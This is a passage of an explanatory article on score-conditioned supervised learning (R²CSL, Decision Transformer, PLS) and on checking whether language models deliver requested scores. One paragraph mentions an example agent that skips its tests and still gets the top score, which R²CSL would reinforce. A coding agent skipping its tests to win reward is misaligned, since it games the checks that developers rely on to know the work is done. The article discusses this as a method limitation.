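Requesting higher scores improved performance only where the recordings already included an expert, so those gains are not clear evidence of extrapolation. On the weaker recordings, higher requests made performance worse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found no useful extrapolation in a controlled test. When they requested a total reward that no example from the starting point had reached, the model reproduced the behavior in the data.

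The last column shows results for R²CSL, a method from Liu and colleagues that replaces the user's guess with a target from the data. A second network estimates the highest total that past attempts earned from the current situation, and that estimate becomes the requested score. R²CSL did well on all four sets without any tuning of the request.

The second network predicts a high percentile of past totals. The right percentile depends on how many of the recorded runs were good, because one that is too low gives the total of a mediocre run. In a navigation task where 10% of the recorded runs were good, a setting of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1% were good, 0.99 worked and 0.90 failed.

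### Combining parts of different attempts

A dataset may show how to do every part of a task without containing any attempt that does the whole task. Researchers call the ability to combine such parts *stitching*. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that score conditioning can't do it in general, even with unlimited data. Their example has the same structure as this invented one, in which a coding agent must find a bug and then fix it:

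- Half the attempts that start from a bug report open the right file and half open the wrong one. All of them then make a bad edit and score 0.
- Other attempts start with a user who names the right file. The agent opens it, makes the correct edit and scores 1.

Together, these attempts show how to get from the bug report to a correct fix. But no attempt that starts from a bug report scores 1, so the model was never trained on a request for 1 at that starting point. If the user asks for 0, the model opens the right file half the time and then, still conditioned on 0, may make the bad edit.

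A network might still generalise correctly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by training networks to steer a point around a wall. On an easy dataset, copying the usual first moves led to a place from which other runs had reached the goal. RvS, which receives only the current position, did almost as well there as value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it reads the whole history, and no run with that history had reached the goal. When the researchers added runs that started in the wrong direction, RvS failed too. A language model also reads the whole conversation, so it may have the same difficulty, although its general training could help it recognise that two situations are alike.

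R²CSL improves on this by choosing a new target at each step, without requiring the targets to be consistent. From the bug report, the best past score is 0, so the agent opens the right file half the time. Once the right file is open, the best past score is 1, and the agent makes the correct edit, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, such a policy is always at least as good as one with consistent targets.

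They then showed how to close the remaining gap by changing the labels. Working backwards through each attempt, the method replaces a step's label with

the larger of (reward + best label available from the next situation) and (reward + this attempt's own next label).

The step that opened the right file was labeled 0 because the attempt failed. Its new label is the larger of 0 + 1 and 0 + 0, which is 1. The step that opened the wrong file keeps its label of 0. After retraining, the agent opens the right file every time it is asked for a score of 1. For a deterministic task of H steps, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that the data covers. Previously, this result was limited to value-based methods.

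In practice, learned values still make a large difference. The table shows the average over nine robot datasets and the result in a medium-sized maze where success depends on stitching. It leaves out the repeated relabelling, which Liu and colleagues analysed only in theory. QT is a transformer guided by value estimates.

| Method | Robot average | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| RvS, best fixed request | 58.2 | 0.2 |
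| R²CSL with RvS | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 0.0 |
| R²CSL with Decision Transformer | 76.4 | 3.4 |
| R²CSL with learned values | 84.9 | 48.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 59.3 |

Better targets alone barely helped in the maze. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead adds an estimate of the chance of reaching the goal to supervised learning and trains the model to raise that estimate.

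R²CSL handles luck poorly. In the example of the agent that can skip its tests, the best score in the data is 1, so R²CSL would set the requested score to 1 and the agent would always skip its tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail badly when outcomes are random, and that they have no theoretical solution within score conditioning. A developer of a conversational agent might therefore need both average scores as labels and some way to stitch attempts together.

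### Measuring what each request delivers

Wachi and colleagues plotted requested against obtained scores for robots that must earn rewards while keeping a safety cost, a running total of penalties, below a limit. They used an existing version of the Decision Transformer that takes a target for both reward and cost. The actual cost was above the target on some tasks and far below it on others. On one task, it was above some targets and below others.

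The PLS paper proves that, under conditions including near-determinism, most of the gap between request and result varies smoothly with the request and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded attempts. Because of this smoothness, measurements at a few requests can predict the results of others. PLS uses these predictions to choose requests without changing the model. It starts with a cautious request known to be safe, measures the results, and fits a curve with a margin of error. It then tries only requests whose predicted cost stays below the limit even on a pessimistic estimate, and eventually settles on the one with the highest reward.

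The table compares PLS with the usual practice of requesting the highest reward in the data and a cost equal to the limit. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Task | Usual requests: reward, cost | PLS: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 0.47, 2.23 | 0.41, 0.77 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.60, 1.12 | 0.59, 0.90 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68, 0.12 | 0.83, 0.42 |

PLS was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit on all nine tasks. It finds good requests for an existing model, but it can't get the model to do something that no request would produce. The limit applies to average cost, so single attempts may exceed it.

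Developers of language models can make the same kind of plot with little compute. For each property, they can generate a few hundred responses to held-out prompts at each of several requested scores, then plot the average score obtained against the score requested. If the two match, the points lie near the diagonal. A flat line means that the request has no effect on the score. A line that rises and then levels off or falls suggests that the higher requests are beyond the range covered by the training data, which a histogram of the training scores on the same axis would confirm. Plotting easy and hard prompts separately shows whether the data falls short only for the hard ones. A second plot with an independent scorer can expose errors that the training scorer makes consistently.

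With reward tokens, the plot can show how often a response's score falls in the requested bin. The bin boundaries change during training, so the developer should choose one fixed set before making the plot.

Plots for single properties can look good even when the model fails on combinations. Developers can check for this by raising the requested humour score while holding the requested harmlessness score fixed, and seeing whether harmlessness stays level. They can also request high scores on every property and count the responses that meet all the requests. Testing all 250 of MaRio's token combinations with 100 responses each would take 25,000 responses. Most developers could start with the combination of all top tokens and the combinations that lower just one of them.

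Suppose 80% of responses reach the top bin when the user requests either of two properties alone, but only 5% reach the top bin for both when the user requests both. The developer can generate several thousand responses to the combined request and add the successful ones to the training data, which may raise the rate. If a combination produces no successes, the developer needs examples from elsewhere, such as a stronger teacher model, or should stop offering that combination.
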